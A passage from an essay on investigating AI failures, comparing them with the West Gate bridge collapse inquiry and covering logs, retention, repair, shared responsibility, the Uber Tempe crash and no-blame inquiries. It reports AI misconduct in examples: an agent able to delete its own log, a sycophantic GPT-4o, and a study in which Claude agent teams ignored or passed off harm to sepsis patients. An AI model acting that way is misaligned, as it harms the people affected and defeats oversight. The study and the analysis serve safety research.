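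For incidents in general, they recommend that companies keep three sets of records:

- **Activity logs** should cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters, with times and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions.
- **System documentation** should cover training, testing and safeguards, with a log of the changes in each version. The exact version and settings are also needed to reconstruct a run.
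- **Tool information** should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access, what it attempted, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after.

When a bank's AI assistant empties the wrong account, the explanation could depend on the state of the bank's software at the time. Suppose the log shows that the model issued a command to close account 4417. The command may have been reasonable if the software had attached that number to the wrong customer. Investigators can find this out only if the bank kept a copy of the customer's record as it stood at that moment. Users may hold other evidence, such as their browser settings or the permissions they gave an agent.

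The framework covers the technical system better than the company behind it. Ezell and colleagues draw partly on a scheme for classifying aviation accidents that includes organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their three sets of records leave out internal messages, minutes of meetings and staff testimony. Such evidence made up much of the case against Freeman Fox. With only the equivalent of activity logs and system documentation, the West Gate commissioners could have learned about the bolts and the faulty calculations, but not about the unanswered letters or the embarrassment over strengthening the bridge.

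### How long records last

According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Later that year it extended the period to five years for consumers who let it train models on their conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered some business customers zero data retention, under which they do not normally store conversations.

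Hindshaw wrote in a diary on 9 September that the kentledge had overstressed the steel. A 30-day deletion rule at West Gate would have erased that entry on 9 October, six days before the collapse, and the letters about the erection method years earlier. Automatic deletion especially hinders the search for underlying causes, because the evidence of them is older than the failure.

How long a company should keep logs depends on how long the harm takes to appear. A customer will probably notice an empty account within days, but a pattern of discriminatory lending may take a year to show up in the statistics. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest a longer initial period in risky settings, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases from users' accounts.

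Under the EU's AI Act, developers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and developers must keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. The EU has postponed these and other duties.

Companies can suspend routine deletion once they expect an investigation, but some have not. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had not preserved employees' chat messages for an antitrust case over its app store. Google had let employees decide whether to turn on chat history, and its software deleted many chats after 24 hours if they didn't.

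A company should keep an agent's log on a separate system that the agent cannot change. An agent that can delete a database could also destroy its own log if the log is inside that database.

### Repairing a dangerous system

A company that repairs its AI system after an incident may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem. A developer that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way "which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

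The restriction, like the duty to report, probably has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin. Even then it will not cover most general-purpose chatbots. It is also directed at developers, and a bank that rewrote its assistant's standing instructions after an incident would usually be a deployer. The rule might therefore not cover the change most likely to hide the cause.

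The restriction allows urgent repairs, because a developer must inform the authorities but does not need their permission. A longer freeze could be dangerous. For example, keeping the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in use for investigators would have exposed more users to harm.

A duty to notify the authorities would not by itself stop a developer from installing a repair and deleting the faulty version an hour later, unless another duty required it to keep a copy. A better rule would require the developer to save the system before altering it, unless saving it would delay an urgent repair. A developer can normally avoid the choice that rescuers at West Gate faced between saving people and leaving the steel untouched, because it can switch a system off or restore an older version while keeping the faulty one in storage.

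The developer and deployer should save the model's instructions, filters, tools and stored memories along with its weights, because the same model can behave differently if any of these change. They cannot save everything outside their control. If an agent acted on a web page that has since changed, investigators will need the text the agent received, which may be recorded only in the activity log.

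### Private and secret evidence

Complete logs contain people's medical questions, bank details and private messages. Removing names helps only partly, because people often identify themselves in what they write. Longer retention also increases the damage a thief could do. With steady usage, a company holds about six times as many conversations if it keeps logs for six months instead of 30 days.

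Preserving evidence can conflict with protecting privacy, as a copyright case showed. In May 2025, at the request of The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The general duty to save new output ended that September. An order limited to the product, dates and kind of conversation involved in an incident would intrude on far fewer people.

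Developers have their own reasons for secrecy. Competitors could use a model's weights or the details of its training, and criminals could use a description of its weaknesses. A company may also call evidence a trade secret because it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the evidence.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and settings that are not sensitive, and that investigators be able to ask for the complete records. In severe cases, investigators could examine the model on the developer's premises, or through a connection that shows some or all of its internal workings without handing over the weights. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes worked with OpenAI in a similar way when they tested its o1 model before release.

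Working on the developer's premises protects the weights but makes investigators depend on the company's computers and staff. They would need to choose their own tests, keep their own notes and confirm that they had the right version of the model. Ezell and colleagues also warn that the regulators allowed to see confidential evidence may lack the expertise to analyse it. An inquiry could bring in outside specialists under a duty of confidentiality, much as Pascoe brought in engineers, a metallurgist and a chemist.

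The public still needs enough evidence to check the conclusions. In aviation, US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit voice recordings but lets it release transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI inquiry could likewise publish the few exchanges that support its findings, with personal details removed, and let independent researchers examine the rest under supervision. Those researchers could then challenge the inquiry's reading of the logs, as Gregson and Humphrys challenged the Commission's reading of the strikes.

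## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

The second objection to using West Gate as a model is that AI failures have too many contributors for anyone to divide responsibility among them. An inquiry can learn from logs, letters and testimony what everyone did before a failure and still be unsure whom to hold responsible. When the bank's assistant empties the wrong account, the bank and the firms that supplied its model and software can each blame the others.

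### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish a minister who knew nothing about the decision, while blaming the whole group treats the official who pushed a dangerous policy through the same as the one who typed it. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

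The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers, its manufacturer's managers and the staff who used it all contributed to the accidents. She also described three other obstacles to accountability: people accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

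Much of the difficulty in dividing responsibility comes from treating three questions as one. The first, causal contribution, is whether someone's act or omission helped cause the failure. The second, duty, is whether they should have acted differently, given their job, what they knew or should have found out, and what they had the power to change. The third, legal liability, is whether a court has grounds to punish them or order them to pay compensation.

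The questions of who contributed to a failure, who breached a duty and who must pay for the damage often have different answers. The workers who took the bolts out of span 10-11 contributed to its fall, but they were following engineers' instructions. An engineer who approves calculations without reading them breaches a duty even if the calculations turn out to be right. A contract can protect a careless company from paying for damage it caused.

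Causal contributions can't be divided into percentages that add up to 100. If span 10-11 would have stood without the kentledge, and would also have stood without the unbolting, then all 35 deaths depended on each of them. When courts split damages 70 to 30 between two defendants, they base the split largely on how badly each behaved.

### Contracts S and E

West Gate had only a handful of companies, and it had the problem of many hands anyway, largely because of two contracts.

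The Authority hired WSC under Contract S, a heavily amended version of a standard Australian form. The contract required Freeman Fox to provide design calculations, but Freeman Fox had not signed it, and WSC never received the calculations. Charrett reports that the commissioners criticised the drafting for trying to bind companies that were not parties to the contract. The Authority could have put the requirement in its own agreement with Freeman Fox.

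When John Holland took over the lifting and joining, the Authority used a different kind of agreement. Under Contract E, it paid the company's costs plus a fee for what was mostly the management of labour. The contract also protected John Holland from claims over defects or unfinished work unless the company had been grossly negligent.

The engineering decisions fell to the consultants, which made their work harder, but their contract still required only the ordinary skill, care and diligence of their profession. The commissioners thought the Authority could easily have avoided this mismatch by amending the contract.

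Freeman Fox's resident engineer in Melbourne often could not get answers from the firm in London. During the hearings Barber remarked that "too many things seem to happen with nobody being specifically responsible", according to Gregson and Humphrys's chapter in Sheldon and colleagues. Barber also expressed sympathy for Hindshaw, who had asked London for guidance and apparently never got it in writing.

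Sharing a check between two people can make it less reliable. Suppose an engineer with sole charge of a check would catch 90% of serious errors. Two engineers who each rely on the other might catch only 60% each. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The drop in reliability was much greater at West Gate, because neither Freeman Fox nor WSC did the check properly.

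### How the commissioners divided the blame

In a passage quoted by Google Arts & Culture, the commissioners found fault with nearly everyone who had worked on the steel spans, "even the labour engaged in the work". They considered some faults more serious than others.

| Party | Main criticism | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Fox | Careless design, no proper check of the erection method, and poor control of the contractors | "The great part" |
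| WSC | Proposed an unusual method without seeing how much care it needed | Lesser |
| John Holland | Did not see the need for care either, and failed to control its workers | Lesser |
| The Authority | Pressed for speed, which led to hasty decisions | Lesser |
| Unions and workers | Delayed the work and made John Holland hire men it distrusted | Lesser |
| Suppliers of materials | None | None |

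The commissioners had good reasons to put Freeman Fox first. Its design contributed to the collapse, it had accepted the duty to design the bridge and supervise the work, and it had the expertise and authority to stop a dangerous procedure. According to the passage of the report that Hitchings reproduces, the consultants had to be more vigilant because the contractors needed to take extra care, so the contractors' faults did not excuse Freeman Fox. After the Milford Haven collapse, the engineers had assured the workers that West Gate was safe. The commissioners called those assurances "improper" and a breach of duty.

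The finding against the workers is much less well supported. The commissioners argued that strikes, absenteeism and bad weather had delayed the work and so left the span weak for longer, and they described some of the unions' actions as "industrial sabotage". They also criticised the unions for making John Holland take on 22 activists whom WSC had left behind.

Delay may well have contributed to the collapse, since the two halves of span 10-11 might have supported each other better if the crew had finished joining them sooner. But the workers had neither the duty nor the means to calculate how long a half-joined girder could safely stand. When they asked whether the bridge was safe, Hindshaw said it was, and about two-thirds of them voted to return to work. Howard James, an engineer with Maunsell, told the Commission that a structure should be safe at every stage of construction. A span that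 becomes dangerous because of a strike or a wet week lacks an adequate margin of safety, which is the designers' responsibility. John Holland was also partly responsible for its own shortage of labour, since it put off advertising for workers and waited for WSC to release "good men".

Gregson and Humphrys argue that the commissioners spread responsibility so widely that they weakened the criticism of the employers with the greatest duty of care. They find evidence at West Gate of all ten "pathways" to disaster that the Australian researcher Michael Quinlan identified from mining accidents, including ignored warnings, economic pressure and failures by regulators. However, these pathways are so broad that they would probably fit most industrial disasters, and finding all ten does not show which mattered most.

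Gregson and Humphrys are only partly right that the commissioners spread the blame, because the commissioners stated "unequivocally" that most of it belonged to Freeman Fox. They did also blame the workers, and the unions had no lawyers at the hearings after the first day to contest that finding.

They have a stronger case on regulation. The project had so little outside supervision that the state arguably belonged on the commissioners' list. The Authority largely supervised itself, with help from former public servants and academics. Its general manager, Cecil Wilson, had come from the Country Roads Board, which was supposed to approve the plans. The inspectors on the site worked for the consultants whose bridge they were inspecting. One of them, Enness, kept quiet about the removal of the bolts and already had a job waiting with the Authority. William Brown, a partner in Freeman Fox, testified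 that the firm would depart from a design code if it thought that would serve its client.

The Authority thought it had received too much of the blame. Its chairman, Oscar Meyer, accepted some responsibility but called some of the findings "exaggerated" in the New Zealand Press Association's *Bridge finding criticised*. He said the Authority had clearly defined who was responsible for what, and rejected the criticism that Wilson had failed to inspect the bridge properly.

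The contracts and one of the commissioners' findings are strong evidence against Meyer's claim that responsibilities were clear. The commissioners found that the Authority already had serious doubts about the design while it was negotiating with John Holland, but kept pressing for completion. Meyer also had a financial reason to minimise the Authority's role, because the Authority was considering a claim against Freeman Fox.

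The commissioners did not accuse the Authority of saving money at the expense of safety, and Charrett notes that the Authority set no particular limit on spending where safety was at risk. But delay was expensive, because the Authority was paying high interest on its loans and WSC faced penalties for finishing late. WSC had won the work with a bid $750,000 below the next lowest.

### Contributors who never meet

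The West Gate companies knew one another, and Barber could call their engineers as witnesses, whereas a language model's training data may come from millions of people who will never hear of the bank or its customers. The objection that there are too many contributors is weak if it rests on people like these. Someone who posted bad financial advice on a forum in 2012 may have contributed slightly to the emptying of the account, but had no duty to prevent it. An inquiry can set such people aside, as the commissioners set aside the suppliers of steel, and concentrate on those who had both a duty and some power to act. For the bank's assistant, this might leave four or five organisations.

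More seriously, those organisations may not have contracts with one another. Suppose the base model's developer knows from its tests that the model sometimes confuses account numbers. The bank needs this information, but its contract is with the firm that adapted the model, and that firm never asked for the test results. The bank is then in WSC's position, relying on analysis it has no right to see.

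Article 25 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this. It requires developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Unlike the duty in Contract S, this one falls on the company that holds the information. But it covers only high-risk systems, and it exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

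When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. The developer cannot see who these users are, what they ask or how they have changed the model, and it cannot withdraw their copies. An inquiry therefore has to judge the developer mainly on what it did before release, such as how it tested the model, which misuses it could have foreseen and what it told users about known faults. A company that later removes safeguards or connects the model to customers' accounts takes on duties of its own.

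Investigators can separate some of these contributions by replaying the same recorded inputs through the original and altered models, though this won't settle whether anyone acted carelessly. If only the altered model fails, the alteration contributed to the failure. If both fail, investigators should look more closely at the original developer and at the bank's decision to choose that model.

Responsibility is also hard to divide when no contributor specified the harmful behaviour. A programmer who writes a faulty line of code has determined what the program will do, even if by mistake, but nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction telling GPT-4o to flatter people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't fully predict or control the machines' behaviour and so can't fairly be held responsible for it.

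This argument works better for particular acts than for kinds of act. The bank's staff could have predicted that an assistant with unchecked access to accounts would sometimes make a serious mistake, even though they could not have known which account it would empty. Similarly, the law holds an owner who lets a dangerous dog run loose responsible for the bite, whoever the victim is. The duty is to test the system for foreseeable faults and limit the damage it can do, and an inquiry can check whether anyone did so.

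### Teams of AI agents

Developers now also build teams of AI agents that divide a job among themselves, so the problem of many hands can arise within a single product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

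In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case of sepsis would be fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program that kept to it would miss half the cases. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to favour.

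The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that would avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a model working alone, or for a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

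To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a danger when others could act. They had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the program. When they noticed harm elsewhere, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent.

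The researchers then calculated how much of the difference between arrangements remained after they accounted for these three behaviours. The figures combine all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
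| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. The safety document set out the safety requirements for the whole system before the manager divided up the work. Agents did not test the whole program more often when they had the document, so it seems to have helped by making them more cautious in their own parts. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety reliably helped.

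That last result is relevant to West Gate, where several people had some responsibility for safety and none effectively controlled the whole job. Hindshaw came closest to being a safety lead, but John Holland's staff often ignored him.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign runs to include a test of the whole program, so runs with a test may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, and all the models came from one developer.

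An agent that keeps to its assigned part may be doing what its developer wants, because agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. When a team of such agents fails, an inquiry should therefore ask why the team's designers put nobody in charge of the whole task. It could also rerun the task with a safety lead to see whether the failure disappears.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

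The Tempe crash of 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, is one of the most thoroughly investigated failures of an AI system, and at least five parties contributed to it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, and lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

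| Seconds before impact | What happened | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | 44.3 |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar switched between "other" and "vehicle", still not in the path | About 45 |
| 2.6 | Lidar classified her as a bicycle, not in the path | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | Lidar reported an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round it | 43.8 |
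| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second wait | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | The wait ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently | 40.5 |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel | 39.0 |

Uber's engineers had added the wait because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake firmly only if it could avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

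A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. When the wait began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The police calculated that this car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it needed 19.3²/(2 × 9), or about 21 metres, to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. Uber's limits, however, let the deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Even without the wait, braking within those limits would have cut the speed at impact only to 30–35 mph.

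The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. In an emergency, almost everything depended on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

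Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checking the recordings from the cameras that faced them. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, a tendency known as automation complacency. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing cars with an operator on board. Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, was crossing at night away from a crosswalk.

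The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight came last. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls it inexplicable that the NTSB put the operator first, because its own analysis had focused on how repeating a route so often reduces vigilance.

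The West Gate commissioners would probably have reversed the order. Like the removal of the bolts, the operator's distraction was the last step before an accident. It endangered people near one car, while Uber's reliance on a single, poorly supervised operator endangered people near every car it tested this way. But the operator was more to blame than the workers at West Gate, because watching the road was the operator's main duty and Uber had trained the operator to do it.

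The NTSB's recommendations were closer to the Commission's approach than its ranking of causes was. Of the six, two went to Arizona, one to Uber, one to an association of state motor vehicle authorities and two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. NHTSA did not appear in the ranking. None of the recommendations was about punishing or retraining the operator.

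The courts dealt with fewer people. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez, who had designed neither the software nor the system of supervision, was the only person convicted. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court ruled on the company's liability to them.

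### Cars without a driver

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a human driver, so investigators can no longer name a distracted operator as the main cause of a crash. In the United States, several bodies share the work. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes. The NTSB studies selected cases in depth. State agencies can suspend permits, and the police investigate possible crimes.

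In January 2026 the NTSB began to investigate why Waymo robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. NHTSA was already examining similar incidents, and Waymo had issued a recall to change its software. These investigations began even though no one had been killed, whereas the engineers at West Gate dealt with the buckle on the east span among themselves.

Dividing an investigation among agencies recreates a version of the problem of many hands, because each agency sees only part of the evidence. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

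Some lawmakers have decided in advance who must answer for a car without a driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of a traffic violation to a driverless car's manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a named company to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the Act's main provisions into force in 2027. Under an earlier British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person does not have to wait while the software developer, the carmaker and the sensor supplier argue about who was to blame.

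## Powers, independence and blame

An insurer can compensate an injured passenger without knowing whose mistake caused the crash, but investigators trying to find out need documents and testimony that companies may prefer to keep private. The West Gate commissioners had the legal power to obtain both, although critics have questioned how independently they used it.

### How the Commission got its evidence

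Witnesses testified under oath, so a deliberate lie was a crime. Companies had to produce the documents the commissioners demanded, and the commissioners and the companies' lawyers could then cross-examine each witness. Documents and questioning were more useful together. Without Fernie's telex about stiffening the splices, for example, perhaps nobody would have thought to ask the questions that led to Fernie's admission.

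Each company stood to gain if the blame fell on another, so its lawyers had a motive to look for weaknesses in the others' accounts. The two engineers among the commissioners could also challenge technical witnesses directly. In their chapter for Sheldon and colleagues, Gregson and Humphrys reproduce an exchange in which one of them, Shirley-Smith, asked Roberts, the bridge's designer, whether engineers had learned more from disasters than from successes. Roberts complained of an "atmosphere of caution" since the Milford Haven collapse. When Shirley-Smith pointed out that men's lives depended on safe construction, Roberts replied that too much caution "sets back the practice".

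The Commission also left a transcript that others could read. Gregson and Humphrys say that most later writers have relied on the final report alone. They went back to the transcript and found evidence that the commissioners had passed over. Thomas Greenwood, who worked for John Holland, had testified that managers resisted a safety committee because they thought a safety officer would just "walk up and down and look for faults". When an inquiry publishes its evidence as well as its conclusions, readers can correct it, even fifty years later, instead of having to trust it.

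### The commissioners' independence

The Victorian government chose the commissioners and wrote their terms of reference. It had also left the Authority largely unsupervised, so ministers had something to lose from a thorough inquiry into regulation.

The sharpest complaint concerned Shirley-Smith, who had been a witness in the Milford Haven inquiry. According to Gregson and Humphrys, he had long-standing personal and professional ties to Roberts, to Sir Ralph Freeman, the founder of Freeman Fox, and to Freeman's son of the same name, who ran the firm when it took on West Gate. Barber raised the matter on the second day of hearings, after comment in the press. He said Shirley-Smith had not worked for Freeman Fox since 1936 and was beyond reproach. Barber could not have removed Shirley-Smith anyway, because Parliament had named him in the Act. Clyde Holding, the Labor opposition leader, later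 said the party would have opposed the appointment if it had known about these connections.

Australian courts now test for apparent bias by asking whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that a judge would not bring an impartial mind to the question. A close friendship with the designer under investigation could meet that test whatever the judge went on to decide. The commission's findings count against actual bias on Shirley-Smith's part, because they put most of the blame on his friends' firm. Gregson and Humphrys wonder whether the damning evidence against Freeman Fox encouraged Shirley-Smith to find fault elsewhere too, particularly with the unions. They have no direct evidence of this, and Barber may have been inclined to fault the unions anyway. When a manager testified that more site engineers would have raised productivity, because work teams would have had fewer questions,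 Barber replied, "Satan finds some mischief still for idle hands".

Few people in 1970 knew enough about large box girders to judge the design, and many of them knew one another. The commissioners' connections became known when it was too late to choose someone else. An inquiry into a frontier AI model would have a similar difficulty, since many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The government could reduce the problem by publishing candidates' connections before appointing anyone.

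The terms of reference changed after the hearings had started. Kenneth Marks, the unions' barrister, feared that the original wording would limit the inquiry to what had happened on the day of the collapse. He asked the commissioners to examine safety procedures on the site, whether anyone had broken the law, and whether the existing laws were good enough to prevent more deaths. Barber refused. The government later added the question about the design of span 10-11, which led to the Commission's most important findings, but it added nothing about regulation.

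The unions took no formal part after the first day because they could not agree with the government on who would pay their legal costs. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represented them, asked for help with costs of about $10,000. Bolte refused, telling Parliament that the Commission would represent the public, "which includes the trade union movement". When a Labor member objected that other parties had lawyers, Bolte answered that those parties had paid for their own.

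Bolte's argument has some merit, since commissioners are supposed to look after the public interest and should not need every group to hire a barrister. But the companies had a strong interest in blaming strikes for the weakness of the span, and nobody at the hearings had the job of testing that claim on the workers' behalf. The state could have paid $10,000 for someone to do so, and the report would have been better tested.

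### Investigation without blame

Aviation authorities developed a different kind of inquiry. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the only purpose of investigating an accident is to prevent another one, and investigators must not try to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB works this way. It can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to give evidence, but its proceedings have no opposing sides. Federal law bars lawyers from using the Board's final report in a lawsuit for damages, though they can still use the factual material its staff collect.

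The NTSB invites companies, unions and other organisations with technical knowledge to take part in an investigation, but excludes lawyers and anyone representing people who are claiming compensation. This gives its small staff quick access to the engineers who know the aircraft. It also means that a manufacturer helps to examine its own product while the victims' families cannot take part. The Board limits the manufacturer's influence by writing the analysis and conclusions itself.

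On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB held a hearing that July, published more than 19,000 pages of evidence and considered its final report within a year. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", and that finding an error is the start of an investigator's work. When an Amtrak train hit a truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022, the Board found that the crossing's layout made approaching trains hard to see, and it did not blame the truck's driver. The state's governor was then able to deal with 49 other crossings as well.

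Taken literally, Homendy's statement is too strong. An error can result from bad design and still help cause an accident, as the unbolting at West Gate did. The statement makes more sense as advice about what to change, because a new driver at the same crossing would face the same danger. The NTSB has not always followed this advice, as its ranking of causes in the Tempe crash shows.

A no-blame investigation can still criticise. After the spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, the NTSB cited its builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to guard against a single human error. Under NTSB rules, the West Gate commissioners could have published much the same criticism of Freeman Fox as they did, but they would have had to leave out how the blame was shared.

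### Candour and accountability

The main argument for leaving out blame is that people who fear punishment hide what they know. A simple model shows when they will. Suppose an engineer who admits a mistake expects a penalty F. An engineer who conceals it may escape, but with probability q investigators find out and impose F plus an extra penalty K for the concealment. Someone who cares only about the penalties will admit the mistake if

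F < q(F + K), which is the same as q > F/(F + K).

If F and K are equal, the engineer confesses only if the chance of discovery is above one-half. Halving F or doubling K lowers that threshold to one-third. Immunity from prosecution reduces F, but not to zero, because the engineer may also fear dismissal or the contempt of colleagues. Laws against perjury increase K, and the power to seize documents increases q. A no-blame investigator may therefore still need a subpoena.

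In 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way of warning other airlines. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over running the scheme in 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although the scheme does not protect anyone who has committed a crime.

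The reply is that the public and the bereaved are owed more than a list of lessons. If a manager ignored a warning and someone died, the family may reasonably want to know the manager's name and see some consequence. Punishment can also prevent harm, because managers who expect no consequence may take more risks. Gregson and Humphrys argue that, without criminal charges against those responsible, the West Gate Commission achieved little of substance beyond adding to the historical record and calming public anger. They probably undervalue the Commission's explanation, from which other engineers learned what to fear, but they are right to distinguish explanation from justice.

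The two aims conflict less if investigators distinguish honest mistakes from recklessness and lies. The threat of prison will not make an engineer who misreads a table more careful, and it will make them less forthcoming. But it could deter an executive from hiding a test result. Safety specialists say an organisation that makes this distinction has a "just culture". Deciding who should make it is the hard part, because a company can call its own recklessness an honest mistake.

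Some institutions separate safety investigations from those that serve the courts. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds a safety investigation, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation that produces a public report for families and the courts. The second team collects its own testimony. In Britain, a judge decides which evidence from a safety investigation the police can have. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the High Court allowed the police to have film from cameras in the cockpit, but not the statements the pilot had given to air accident investigators. The film would have existed without any promise of confidentiality, but future pilots might refuse to talk to investigators if the police could read what they said.

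Australia's federal royal commissions combine the jobs. Witnesses generally must answer questions even if the answers might incriminate them, but those answers cannot be used against them in most criminal or civil cases. This protection, called use immunity, does not stop the police from following up leads from the answers.

### Robodebt and the Post Office

Two public inquiries have tested these powers on failed computer systems.

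| | Robodebt Royal Commission, Australia | Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| System | A formula that averaged people's yearly income | Accounting software for post office branches |
| Started | August 2022 | September 2020, with legal powers from June 2021 |
| Chair | Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland | Sir Wyn Williams, a retired High Court judge |
| Witnesses | More than 100 | Nearly 300 |
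| Could witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves? | Generally no, but they had use immunity | Yes |
| Reported | July 2023 | First volume in July 2025 |

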